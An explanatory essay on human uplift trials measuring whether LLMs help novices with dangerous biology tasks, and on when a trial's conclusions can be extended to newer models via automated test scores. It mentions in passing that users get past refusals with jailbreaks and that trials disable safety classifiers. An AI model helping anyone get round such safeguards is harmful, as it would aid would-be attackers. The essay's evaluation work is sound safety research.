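# Carrying the conclusions of human uplift trials forward to newer AI models

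## What an uplift trial measures and how quickly its model is replaced

A human uplift trial measures how much access to an AI model helps people perform a task. In AI safety, the task is usually a dangerous one or a harmless stand-in for it, such as practicing the laboratory skills needed to make a biological weapon. The models are large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that build the most capable models, called "frontier" models, test them for dangerous abilities around the time of release.

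A trial with people is the most direct evidence AI developers can get on whether a model would help a would-be attacker. But by the time a trial has recruited its participants, finished and been published, the developers have usually moved on to newer models. Developers and regulators then have to decide how much they can infer about this year's model from a trial of last year's.

### Two groups, one task

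Uplift is how much better people with access to an AI model perform a task than people without it. The comparison matters because a novice who finishes a task with a chatbot might have finished it with a search engine and a few videos, in which case the chatbot added nothing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, cites a definition that compares the AI model with existing tools such as internet search.

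The organisers usually split participants at random into two groups, one with the model and the internet and the other with the internet alone. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the more able people all end up in one group. Everyone attempts the same task with the same equipment and amount of time, and the organisers compare the share of each group that succeeds. If 10% succeed without the model and 15% with it, the uplift is 5 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5.

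Commercial models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, and many also have classifiers, separate programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous content. For a trial, developers often supply a version without some of these safeguards. With the safeguards on, a finding of little uplift could mean that the model lacked the knowledge or only that it refused to share it, and refusals offer limited reassurance because users keep finding ways around them ("jailbreaks"). McCaslin and colleagues note that reporting only results with safeguards in place can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone finds a jailbreak. Testing without safeguards also shows the developer how much dangerous help they need to block.

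### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 novices, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. It gave 77 of them the internet plus models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with safety classifiers off, and gave the other 76 the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of general training in using LLMs beforehand.

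Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked with low-risk materials on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals, a stocked laboratory and safety training, and had to work out the rest themselves. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The team had registered its main outcome in advance: completing all three "core" tasks. Four of the 77 people with models managed it (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). A plain-language summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, breaks the results down by task:

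| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample, though the difference in cell culture came close (P = 0.059) and was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked.

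So few people finished the core sequence that one or two lucky participants could have reversed which group did better. Hong and colleagues therefore added a post-hoc analysis, which they had not planned in advance, that pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that access to the models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both a drop in the success rate of about a quarter and a rise to more than two and a half times the rate without the models.

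The trial detected no clear uplift, which is a weaker finding than that uplift is small. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the actual rates were so much lower that the trial lacked statistical power. They calculated that it had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core sequence.

The trial does provide evidence against the large effect that many specialists expected. Before the results were in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and biology experts for predictions, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median prediction was that 12% of participants would succeed with the internet alone and 27% with models. At 27%, about 21 people in the group with models would have finished, but four did.

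The finding is also specific to the trial's setting. The participants were beginners, they had eight weeks, and the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials. They practised separate parts of a workflow but never had to combine them into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against reading the result as an estimate of worst-case risk, or of what people could do with extra tools built on the models.

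Uplift depends heavily on the task, as a trial published the same month shows. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on on-screen biology problems as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Uplift in biology is therefore not a single number that one trial could establish.

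*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a second, far smaller laboratory study. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, none with laboratory experience, attempted a routine, harmless task in molecular biology. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Three of the five with o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. The first-attempt gap would have disappeared if one fewer person with o1 and one more without it had finished. Staff experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the effect of o1 even harder to judge.

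Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a pilot and draw no statistical conclusion from it, but one of their observations bears directly on how long such results last. In early runs they used a version of ChatGPT that took video and audio as well as text, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The problem seemed to go away when the team switched to o1, another model from the same company, which made different mistakes on the same task.

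### Automated scores

Most safety testing involves no participants. Automated scores come from giving a model a fixed set of questions or exercises and grading its answers. One such test, the Virology Capabilities Test, consists of difficult virology questions, many of them about troubleshooting experiments. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists tested on questions in their own specialties. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 exercises in interpreting raw laboratory data, and compared two of the company's models on it, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

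These tests can cost as much to build as a trial costs to run. One of the Active Site trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, put the cost of the trial at $1.9 million. By the same account, the Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another set of biology tests, $2.9 million. Tests save money later, because a developer can run an existing test on every new model without recruiting anyone, whereas a new trial needs new participants.

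Finding those people takes a lot of work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared a pre-release model against internet access on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. The study's organisers invited over 7,000 people, more than 2,000 of whom registered, and vetted every registrant by hand to arrive at 527 usable teams. Automated tests are cheap, but METR cautions that most of them become too easy for new models within months, so someone has to keep paying for harder ones.

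The larger difference is that an automated score measures what a model can do by itself, while uplift also depends on whether a person asks the right question, notices a wrong answer and can carry out the advice. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment is an obvious thing to show a model that can read images. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

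### From model to publication

The Active Site trial began on 26 June 2025 and held its last session on 22 August. The models on offer included OpenAI's o3, released in April, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May, alongside Google's Gemini 2.5 series and several other OpenAI and Anthropic models. Hong and colleagues dated their paper 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session, when o3 was ten months old and Opus 4 nearly nine.

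All three suppliers had newer models by then. The paper's reference list includes the developers' safety reports on Gemini 3 Pro, from December 2025, and on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February 2026. The preparation had taken even longer. METR counts four people working on the trial for over a year, and four frontier models launched while it ran. By contrast, a company typically has a few days to a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release.

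The models changed even during the trial. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, and they could switch freely between suppliers. This makes it hard to name the reference model for comparison with a later one. The 5.2% figure reflects a changing set of models, and the strongest of them may have been available for only the last few sessions.

The Los Alamos pilot had a similar lag. OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024, and had also released o3 and GPT-5 by the paper's date of 15 December 2025.

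Searches up to early November 2026 found no laboratory trial with models released in 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still describes the evidence on uplift in laboratory tasks as mixed. Active Site has said it intends to repeat its study, but for now there are only forecasts of what a repeat would find. After learning the 2025 result, the panel that Parry and colleagues surveyed gave a median forecast of 7% success for the group with models in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. The panel therefore expected very little change, though its previous median forecast had been too high by a factor of five.

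There is some reason to expect more change than that. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the Active Site participants' conversations and notebooks for the cloning task. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having requested the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had started their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. They attribute part of the low success rate to bad advice from the models, including mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and they suggest that trials with newer models could find greater uplift. Nobody can tell how many of the others would have failed at the bench even with a workable plan. But to the extent that errors by the 2025 models caused the null result, it should not carry over to newer models.

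To deal with the delay, METR proposes running trials on a regular schedule, perhaps twice a year, relying on automated tests for models released in between, and using the trials to check the tests. It limits the proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse, for instance by tightening safeguards later, and to cases where a few months of higher risk would be tolerable. Automated scores are no longer enough on their own. Companies used to point out that their models did worse than experts on biology tests, but the models now do better on most of those tests. A high score doesn't show how much a model would help a real person, and a trial shows this only for the models it included.

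A developer can combine a trial's results with automated test scores to assess a newer model. The argument is that if the new model scores no higher on the tests than the model people used in the trial, the trial's conclusion holds for the new model too. This inference has several premises. It can apply to a smaller and cheaper version of the old model, or to an update aimed at something other than biology, since such models may not outscore the old one.

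## The argument and its premises

Call the model in the trial the reference model, R, and the later one the new model, N. The developer's reasoning about N runs as follows:

- The trial found that uplift from R is below a threshold, T.
- On every relevant automated test, N scores no higher than R.
- Therefore, uplift from N is below T.

This is a bridging argument because it extends a trial's conclusion to a model not used in the trial. T could be, for instance, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of novices who complete a task.

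Developers can set out this reasoning as a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is below some stated level. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists comparisons with other systems as one possible basis for a safety case. The bridging argument most closely resembles the inability argument, the claim that a model cannot cause the harm. As *Safety Cases* (2024) describes it, testers choose proxy tasks that a model would need to manage to do the harm, and show that the model fails them even after extra training on them.

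The bridging argument allows N to pass the proxy tasks, as long as R did at least as well on them, because the trial has supposedly shown that a model with R's scores gives little uplift. This makes the argument attractive now that developers can no longer point to failures on most biology tests. But it is still an inability argument, and Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that such arguments are no longer available once a model gives meaningful uplift. The developer then has to argue that safeguards keep people from using the model's capabilities.

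### The five premises

The conclusion about N doesn't follow from the trial and the scores alone. It also needs these premises:

1. The trial supports an upper bound. It shows that uplift from R is below T, which is more than failing to detect any uplift.
2. Score sufficiency: the automated scores cover every ability of the model that affects uplift.
3. Monotonicity: a model with equal or lower capability gives equal or lower uplift.
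4. The developer measured both models' scores under comparable elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget that bring out what a model can do, and that elicitation resembles what real users would have.
5. N's users, and the resources they would have without it, match those in the trial.

Let U(R) and U(N) be the uplift from models R and N. If N scores no higher than R, comparable elicitation and score sufficiency together imply that N is no more capable in any way that affects uplift. By monotonicity, U(N) ≤ U(R). The trial's upper bound gives U(R) < T, so U(N) < T. The premise about users and resources ensures that U means the same thing for both models.

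Inability arguments need a premise similar to score sufficiency. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which deals with hacking, counts proxy tasks as adequate only if failing them implies that the risk is of no concern. Inability arguments have no counterpart to monotonicity, because they don't compare two models. Monotonicity is also open to doubt. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the uplift that trials have measured across successive models, over the whole sequence of steps to a weapon, as low and "non-monotonic".

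### How each premise can fail

Suppose T is 10 percentage points. In an invented trial of R, 400 people have the internet alone and 400 have R as well. In the first group, 40 people (10%) finish the task, and in the second, 52 (13%) do. The uplift is 3 points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 7. R scores 70% on a troubleshooting test and 60% on a planning test, and N scores 68% and 60%. If all five premises hold, uplift from N is at most about 7 points, which is below T.

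Now drop the premises one at a time:

- The trial is smaller, with 40 people in each group, of whom 4 and 5 finish. The measured uplift is about the same, 2.5 points, but the interval runs from −12 to 17. R itself could be over the threshold, so there is no upper bound to pass on to N.
- Both tests consist only of text, and N is much better than R at interpreting photographs of failed experiments. Novices send it photographs and 22% of them finish, an uplift of 12 points. The scores didn't cover the ability that mattered.
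- The tests cover everything relevant, and N really is slightly worse at all of it. But R is right so often that people stop checking its answers, and its occasional errors ruin their work. N makes more mistakes, so people check its answers against other sources, and 21% finish. Uplift has risen to 11 points while capability has fallen.
- The developer tested R with web search and a large computing budget, and N with neither. With the same set-up, N would have scored 80% on troubleshooting. Its users do have web search, and uplift is 13 points.
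- The trial recruited beginners, but N's users include graduate students in biology. With the internet alone 30% of them finish, and with N 45% do, an uplift of 15 points. R might have helped them just as much, but nobody tested it on them.

Someone who is 90% confident in each premise, and regards them as independent, should be only about 59% confident that all five hold. This is the probability that the argument gives a sound reason to think N is below the threshold, not the probability that N is below it, since N could be below it for some other reason. The distance between the trial's upper bound and T also matters. In the invented trial it is about 3 points, so the conclusion would still hold if monotonicity were slightly violated.

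### Which findings carry over

Under the same assumptions about scores and users, a finding of high uplift can also carry over. If a trial shows that uplift from R is above T, and N scores at least as high as R on every test, then uplift from N is also above T. For this, the trial has to provide a lower bound on uplift instead of an upper bound.

| What the trial showed about R | N scores no higher than R on any test | N scores no lower than R on any test |
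|---|---|---|
| Uplift is below the threshold | Uplift from N is also below it | No conclusion: uplift from N may be above it |
| Uplift is above the threshold | No conclusion: uplift from N may be below it | Uplift from N is also above it |

Developers mostly release more capable models over time, so a finding of high uplift should stay useful for longer than a finding of low uplift, which stops applying once a new model scores clearly higher. If N scores higher than R on one test and lower on another, the scores alone don't justify applying either finding to N, and the developer needs a further argument about which test matters more.

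*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that findings from one model may not transfer to another, and that the policy stakes create a strong temptation to generalise. It proposes a template for stating a trial's result: the people and task, the kind of AI access, the estimated effect with its interval, the comparison, the period, and the scope beyond which the claim "requires additional evidence". For the Active Site trial, the statement would be roughly that, among novices attempting three core laboratory tasks over eight weeks, access to mid-2025 models changed the completion rate by a factor of 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), compared with the internet alone. A model from 2026 is outside that scope, and a bridging argument uses automated scores as the additional evidence.

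### Detecting no uplift and ruling it out

The Active Site result also shows why a null result fits in neither row of the table. Hong and colleagues describe their study as a superiority trial, the usual design in medicine, which tests whether one group does better than the other. Researchers assume that the groups do equally well and calculate how surprising the data would be if that were true. If the data would be very surprising, they reject the assumption. Otherwise, they keep it for lack of evidence against it, which doesn't show that it is correct.

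*Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, a review of medical trials, observes that running a trial with fewer people makes a non-significant result more likely but does not make the two treatments more equal. If a null result were enough for a bridging argument, a smaller trial would therefore make it easier to clear a model.

Data can rule out effects beyond a certain size but can't show that an effect is exactly zero, so *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* recommends testing against a range of values. *Through the looking glass* explains that investigators in a medical equivalence trial choose a range around zero and call two treatments equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. A bridging argument needs only the upper end of the interval to be below T, because the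 concern is that a model will help attackers too much.

Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate put the ratio of success rates on a typical task between 0.74 and 2.62. The trial would therefore support an upper bound below T if T were a tripling of the success rate, but not if T were a doubling. If the estimate is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, which fits the 85.5% probability that Hong and colleagues give for any positive effect, there is roughly a one in eight chance that the true ratio is above 2. They say that uplift per task is "likely modest" and that their analysis excludes effects above a factor of 2.6, but both statements are compatible with models doubling a novice's chances.

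The effects the trial can rule out also depend on whether uplift is expressed in percentage points or as a ratio. In percentage points, uplift on the main outcome has a 95% interval from about −10 to 7, by a standard method for comparing two proportions (Newcombe's). The trial therefore rules out a 10-point rise in the share of novices who finish all three core tasks, but it doesn't rule out a doubling of that share, because so few finished that a doubling would add only 6 or 7 points.

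The right scale depends on the risk. If a threshold concerns how many would-be attackers succeed, doubling the success rate doubles that number, however low the starting rate. A bound in percentage points also depends on how hard the task was. With more than eight weeks, more novices might succeed without models, and the same ratio would then produce a larger gap in percentage points.

A threshold stated in words is even harder to compare with an interval. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's "High" level for biology as requiring "meaningful counterfactual uplift to novice actors". Nobody can say whether a trial has ruled out such uplift until someone specifies what ratio or how many percentage points count as meaningful.

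McCaslin and colleagues recommend that reports of uplift experiments state clearly which effects the experiment had the power to detect and which it didn't. A developer who wants to use the trial later needs this information, but also needs to know how well the trial was run. Flaws such as participants ignoring the model, or people in the internet group using one at home, tend to make the two groups look alike, which makes it harder to find uplift and easier to conclude that there is little. The Active Site team blocked AI tools for the internet group, and only 4 of its 76 members reported using any. But METR raises the possibility that trials understate what a model can do for people because many participants are slow to learn how to use it. An upper bound from a trial may therefore not hold for people who use the model better than the participants did.

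### A study with a threshold stated in advance

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* comes closer to what the first premise requires, because its criteria give a number for how much uplift counts. Researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights had people with a little scientific training write plans for hypothetical attacks, none of which were carried out. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

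For each of the four domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), the study had three groups of 35 to 49 people. The first group planned without the model on one day and revised their plans with it on another. The second planned only without the model, and the third only with it. The study could therefore compare plans that people wrote from scratch using the model with plans that others wrote without it. It could also compare each first-group member's plan before and after revision.

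The researchers counted uplift as "material" if at least one measure of plan quality improved by at least 10% of its range in both comparisons, and both improvements were statistically significant after correction for the number of measures. On a measure from 0 to 100, such as an expert's estimate of the chance of success, the average had to rise by at least 10 points.

Only the radiological domain met this test. The study found no material uplift in the biological or nuclear domain. In the chemical domain, the model improved the operational side of existing plans, but not enough to count as material uplift. The quality of the model's instruction predicted these results poorly. Experts rated it as expert-level or better in 69% of model-assisted chemical plans and 68% of radiological ones. This is a reason for caution about score sufficiency, because a test that measured only how expert the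 model's instructions are would have given the two domains nearly the same score.

Amazon then added training data aimed at the problem and updated its content moderation. It tested the changed model under the same framework, rather than inferring from automated scores that the model was now below the threshold. The changed model no longer exceeded the criteria.

The study only partly supports a bridging argument, because its rule puts the burden of proof on showing uplift. If a measure improved by 6 points, with an interval from −1 to 13, the result would count as no material uplift, although the data are compatible with a rise of 13 points. To establish an upper bound, the study would have to show that the interval ends below 10. It reports no intervals and no calculation of statistical power, so "not exceeded" in the biological domain is still a null result, though from a larger study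 than most. Requiring an improvement in both comparisons and correcting for many measures make a null result more likely.

The positive finding has a milder version of the same problem. The rule requires the best estimate to be at least 10 points and the interval to exclude zero, but an interval from 2 to 20 would satisfy both, so meeting the rule doesn't prove that uplift is above the threshold. Also, no group spent a second day revising without the model, so some of the improvement in revised plans may come from the extra hours, which would make the model look more helpful than it was. Nobody tried out the plans, so every figure for their chance of success is an expert's judgment.

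### Two arguments that are easy to confuse with it

A bridging argument needs only the order of two models' scores. Some researchers go further and try to predict the size of uplift from a score. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. They told cybersecurity experts to assume that a criminal group would develop working malware 25% of the time without a model. The experts then estimated how often the group would succeed with a model that could solve a particular exercise but none harder. Their estimates were 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest exercises.

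Unlike the bridging argument, a prediction like this can cover a model stronger than any in a trial. But it needs a whole curve relating scores to uplift, and this curve consists of opinions from a handful of people. Only seven experts answered every question, and Murray and colleagues excluded the answers of two who had misread what was asked. They report wide disagreement among the rest. The forecasts for the Active Site trial were far too high for the group with models, which shows that such opinions can be badly wrong.

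*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also makes an assumption that resembles monotonicity. It requires a test whose tasks have a clear order of difficulty, so that a model that solves a hard task can be expected to solve all the easier ones. This assumption is about the model's own performance, and it could be true even if people sometimes did better with a weaker model.

The other argument is that a model adds little to what people can already get. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes "marginal" risk as how much releasing a model raises or lowers a risk relative to existing alternatives. It comes up mainly with open-weight models, which anyone can download and the developer can't recall. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a model that only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk.

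A claim about marginal risk doesn't require uplift to be low. If existing models already give 20 points of uplift over the internet and a new one gives 21, the new model adds only 1 point, even though its total uplift is far above a threshold of 10. A model with 7 points of uplift is below that threshold, but it adds the full 7 if no other model helps at all. A series of releases could also raise total uplift a lot even if each model adds only a little to the one before.

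Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI used both kinds of comparison for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology, as a well-funded attacker might, and then compared it with OpenAI's o3, which the company had determined to be below its "High" level. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on all the others. This has the form of a bridging argument, except that it starts from the company's determination about o3 instead of an upper bound from a trial. Strictly speaking, the one higher score also breaks the condition that N scores no higher on any test.

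Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from other developers. On most of the tests, one of those models already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the extra training, and they concluded that the release added minimal risk. They hadn't given the other models the same extra training, so they may have overstated how much gpt-oss added. If OpenAI was wrong about o3, Wallace and colleagues would repeat the mistake by comparing gpt-oss with o3, but their comparison with other open-weight models would be unaffected.

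## Does uplift always rise with capability?

Monotonicity is the premise that connects a model's abilities with what people achieve using it. Suppose k skills of a model affect its uplift U, and let cᵢ(R) and cᵢ(N) be the levels of skill i in the reference model R and the new model N. Monotonicity means that, for the same users, task and comparison group, U(N) ≤ U(R) if cᵢ(N) ≤ cᵢ(R) for every i, and U(N) ≥ U(R) if cᵢ(N) ≥ cᵢ(R) for every i. If N is better at some skills and worse at others, monotonicity doesn't determine which model gives more uplift.

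### Why a lower average isn't enough

A model with a lower average score can still provide more uplift. Suppose that two skills matter, planning and troubleshooting. R scores 60 on both, while N scores 50 on planning and 68 on troubleshooting, so N's average is 59, one point below R's. Novices might be able to plan the work from textbooks and get stuck only when an experiment fails, in which case a model's troubleshooting skill matters more than its planning skill. If each point of planning adds 0.01 percentage points of uplift and each point of troubleshooting adds 0.15, R provides 9.6 percentage points of uplift, below a 10-point threshold, and N provides 10.7, above it.

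Uplift rises with both skills in this example, so monotonicity holds. The comparison goes wrong because an average gives the two skills equal weight, even though they don't matter equally for the task. To use an average safely, a developer would have to know how much each skill contributes to uplift. A trial of one model can't show this because it produces a single uplift figure for all the skills together.

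### Reasons to expect monotonicity

A more capable model gives more correct answers, which should help its users more. This fits Rodriguez and colleagues' view that bad advice from the models limited the success rate in the Active Site trial.

A model that is at least as good at everything could, in principle, give any useful answer that a weaker model could. Someone who knew how to ask for the best answers, and when to trust them, would never do worse with the stronger model, which makes monotonicity quite plausible for an ideal user. But a trial measures what happens with actual users, who ask for less than the model could provide and believe some things they shouldn't.

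### How a weaker model could help more

Two models can know the same things but differ in how well they explain them. One might list the steps in order, define the terms and ask what the user sees in the dish, while the other gives a correct but dense paragraph. A multiple-choice test would score them equally. Monotonicity fails here if "capability" means only knowledge. If it also includes skill at explaining, monotonicity still holds, but score sufficiency fails because no test measured that skill. A defender of the bridging argument can always preserve monotonicity by counting more traits as capabilities, but each added trait would need its own test.

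The same goes for confident errors. If two models are each wrong on 30% of questions, but one usually expresses uncertainty when it is wrong, its users know which answers to double-check. In April 2026, Anthropic published experts' assessments of Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model. The experts found that the model stated speculative predictions as confidently as established steps, and that it tended to elaborate on flawed ideas instead of challenging them. A test of well-posed questions can't detect the second problem, because it never presents the model with a flawed idea.

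Trust is a more serious difficulty, because here greater accuracy itself could reduce uplift. Let a be the probability that a model's advice on a step is right, and v the probability that the user catches and fixes an error when it is wrong. The user then gets the step right with probability

a + (1 − a)v = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − v).

Suppose model R is right on 95% of steps, and its users trust it so much that they catch only 10% of its errors. Model N is right on 90% of steps, but its users are warier and catch 70% of its errors. R's users then get each step right 95.5% of the time, and N's users 97%. Over ten independent steps, 63% of R's users finish, compared with 74% of N's.

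This requires a large difference in vigilance. N makes twice as many errors as R, so N's users must let through less than half the share of errors that R's users let through. That is more likely when users who check can easily spot errors, and it may be rare among novices who can't recognise an error at all. Several of Anthropic's experts thought Mythos Preview helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that people may find it harder to notice mistakes outside their own field.

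Help can also be useless below some level. In one of Anthropic's trials, biologists with PhDs wrote a protocol for a difficult virology task, and graders checked it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. People using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures and people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, but nobody in either group wrote a complete protocol. If, as a rough illustration, the 18 failures were equally likely and independent, 0.03% of protocols would have no critical failures at an average of 6.6, 0.7% at an average of 4.3, and 15% at an average of 1.8, the level below which Anthropic would consider the result notable.

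Uplift in the chance of a flawless protocol would therefore stay near zero through many improvements and then climb steeply. This is consistent with monotonicity, but on the steep part, a small difference in skill between models, perhaps too small for the tests to detect, can make a large difference in uplift.

A partly useful model might even be worse than a useless one. It could lead people halfway through an ambitious approach that they can't finish, whereas people with a useless model would give up on it and follow a textbook. This would violate monotonicity but do little damage to the bridging argument. The weaker model gives more uplift only because the stronger one's uplift is negative, and people who ignore the weaker model do about as well as they would with the internet alone. Over-reliance is more worrying because the weaker model can then give a lot of uplift.

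### Predicting the effect of a model that wasn't in the trial

Hospitals face a similar problem with software that predicts disease, because developers update it more often than anyone can run trials. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) works out what a finished trial can show about a later model. Its method needs much weaker assumptions than the bridging argument, and it shows how little we can conclude without stronger ones.

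In this setting, a model takes a patient's data and produces one of a few possible outputs, such as raising an alert for sepsis or staying silent. Researchers randomly assign groups of users, such as hospitals, to one of several models or to no model, and record an outcome such as survival. Each model always produces the same output from the same data.

The outcome depends on the patient, the output and the model's overall performance, for instance its accuracy. Performance matters separately from the output because doctors may take an alert more seriously if it comes from a system that is usually right. Chen and Oberst then make three assumptions, numbered 3.1 to 3.3 in their paper:

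- **Performance monotonicity (3.1):** for the same patient and the same output, a model with better overall performance never leads to a worse outcome.
- **Neutral actions (3.2):** one output, such as staying silent, has the same effect whatever the model's performance, because doctors act as they would without a model.
- **Bounded outcomes (3.3):** the outcome has a known minimum and maximum.

Performance monotonicity is weaker than the monotonicity in the bridging argument because it compares two models only where they produce the same output. A more accurate model usually produces different outputs, so performance monotonicity doesn't imply that the more accurate model is better overall.

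Chen and Oberst demonstrate this with a simulation of four equally common types of patient. The sickest type gains little from an alert because doctors are already watching those patients, but the other three types gain a lot. One new model alerts for the sickest type and one other. By their figures, it is right 62.5% of the time and about 48% of patients survive. Another new model alerts for the other three types. It is right only 47.5% of the time, but about 71% survive. All three assumptions hold in this simulation, and the less accurate model still saves more people. As in the example with planning and troubleshooting, the average doesn't show how well a model does on the cases that matter.

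A trial with two models of different accuracy can show that performance monotonicity is false. Researchers compare how patients fare under each model, looking only at patients for whom both models give the same output. If these patients do worse with the more accurate model, by more than chance would explain, the assumption is wrong. If they don't, the assumption has passed one test but could still fail for other models. A similar test checks the assumption about neutral actions, which is that patients fare equally well under either model when neither raises an alert.

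To bound the effect of a new model, Chen and Oberst go through the types of patient one by one:

1. If the new model gives the neutral output, they use the results of any trial group with that output, including the group without a model.
2. If a trialled model with the same performance gave the same output, they use its results.
3. If a less accurate trialled model gave the same output, its results are a lower bound. If a more accurate one did, its results are an upper bound.
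4. Where the trial provides no bound, they use the minimum or maximum possible outcome.

A hypothetical trial compares model R with no model, and its patients are split equally among three risk groups. R alerts for high-risk and medium-risk patients.

| Patients | Survival without an alert | Survival with an alert from R |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 50% | 65% |
| Medium risk | 70% | 72% |
| Low risk | 90% | never observed |

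Overall survival is 70% without a model and about 76% with R. A new model, A, is more accurate than R and alerts only for high-risk patients. Survival among these patients is at least 65%, as it was with R, and at most 100%. Medium-risk and low-risk patients get no alert, so their survival is 70% and 90%. Averaging the three groups gives an overall survival between 75% and 87%. Survival with A is therefore at least 5 percentage points higher than with no model, although no hospital in the trial used A.

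Another new model, B, is as accurate as R but alerts for every patient. Survival is 65% in the high-risk group and 72% in the medium-risk group, as with R. But nobody has seen what happens when low-risk patients get an alert. The three assumptions allow any outcome for these patients, from doctors saving them all to giving them a treatment that kills them all. Overall survival with B could be anywhere from 46% to 79%, so the trial can't show whether B is better or worse than no model.

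The range for B is 33 points wide because a third of the patients get an output that no similar patient got in the trial. If every patient got such an output, the range would be 0% to 100%. Chen and Oberst prove that nobody can narrow such bounds without adding an assumption. Assuming that alerts can't make a patient worse off, for instance, puts survival with B between 76% and 79%. Chen and Oberst acknowledge that their bounds are pessimistic and that extra assumptions may sometimes be reasonable.

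### From alerts to conversations

In an uplift trial, the outcome would be whether a participant completes the task, and a bridging argument needs the upper bound. Some of Chen and Oberst's approach applies to uplift trials. They recommend including several models in a trial, and an uplift trial could do this by giving one group R and another group an older or smaller model that scores lower on every test. If people with the weaker model did clearly better, monotonicity would be false for that pair. The distinction between what a model tells people and how much they trust it also applies to chatbots, perhaps more than to alerts.

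Their way of reusing data is harder to apply because it depends on finding cases where two models gave the same output. Two chatbots almost never write the same reply. Even if their first replies were identical, their second replies would probably differ, and the users would then ask different questions. Someone would have to decide which replies give the same help, which takes much the same judgement as deciding whether the tests cover everything that matters.

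No output is clearly neutral either. A refusal comes closest, but a participant who spends an hour rephrasing a refused question loses time that someone with only the internet would have spent on the task. Chen and Oberst also reduce a model's performance to a single number, and they admit this may be too simple even for some medical uses.

The problem of unfamiliar outputs is therefore severe for chatbots. In the invented trial from the previous section, 10% of people finished with the internet alone and 13% with R. Suppose a developer could show that N would give nine in ten participants help that was equivalent to R's and trusted no more, and that 13% of R's users in those cases finished. Without further assumptions, the remaining tenth of participants might all finish with N. The upper bound on N's completion rate is then 0.9 × 13% + 10% = 21.7%, an uplift of 11.7 points, which is above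 the 10-point threshold.

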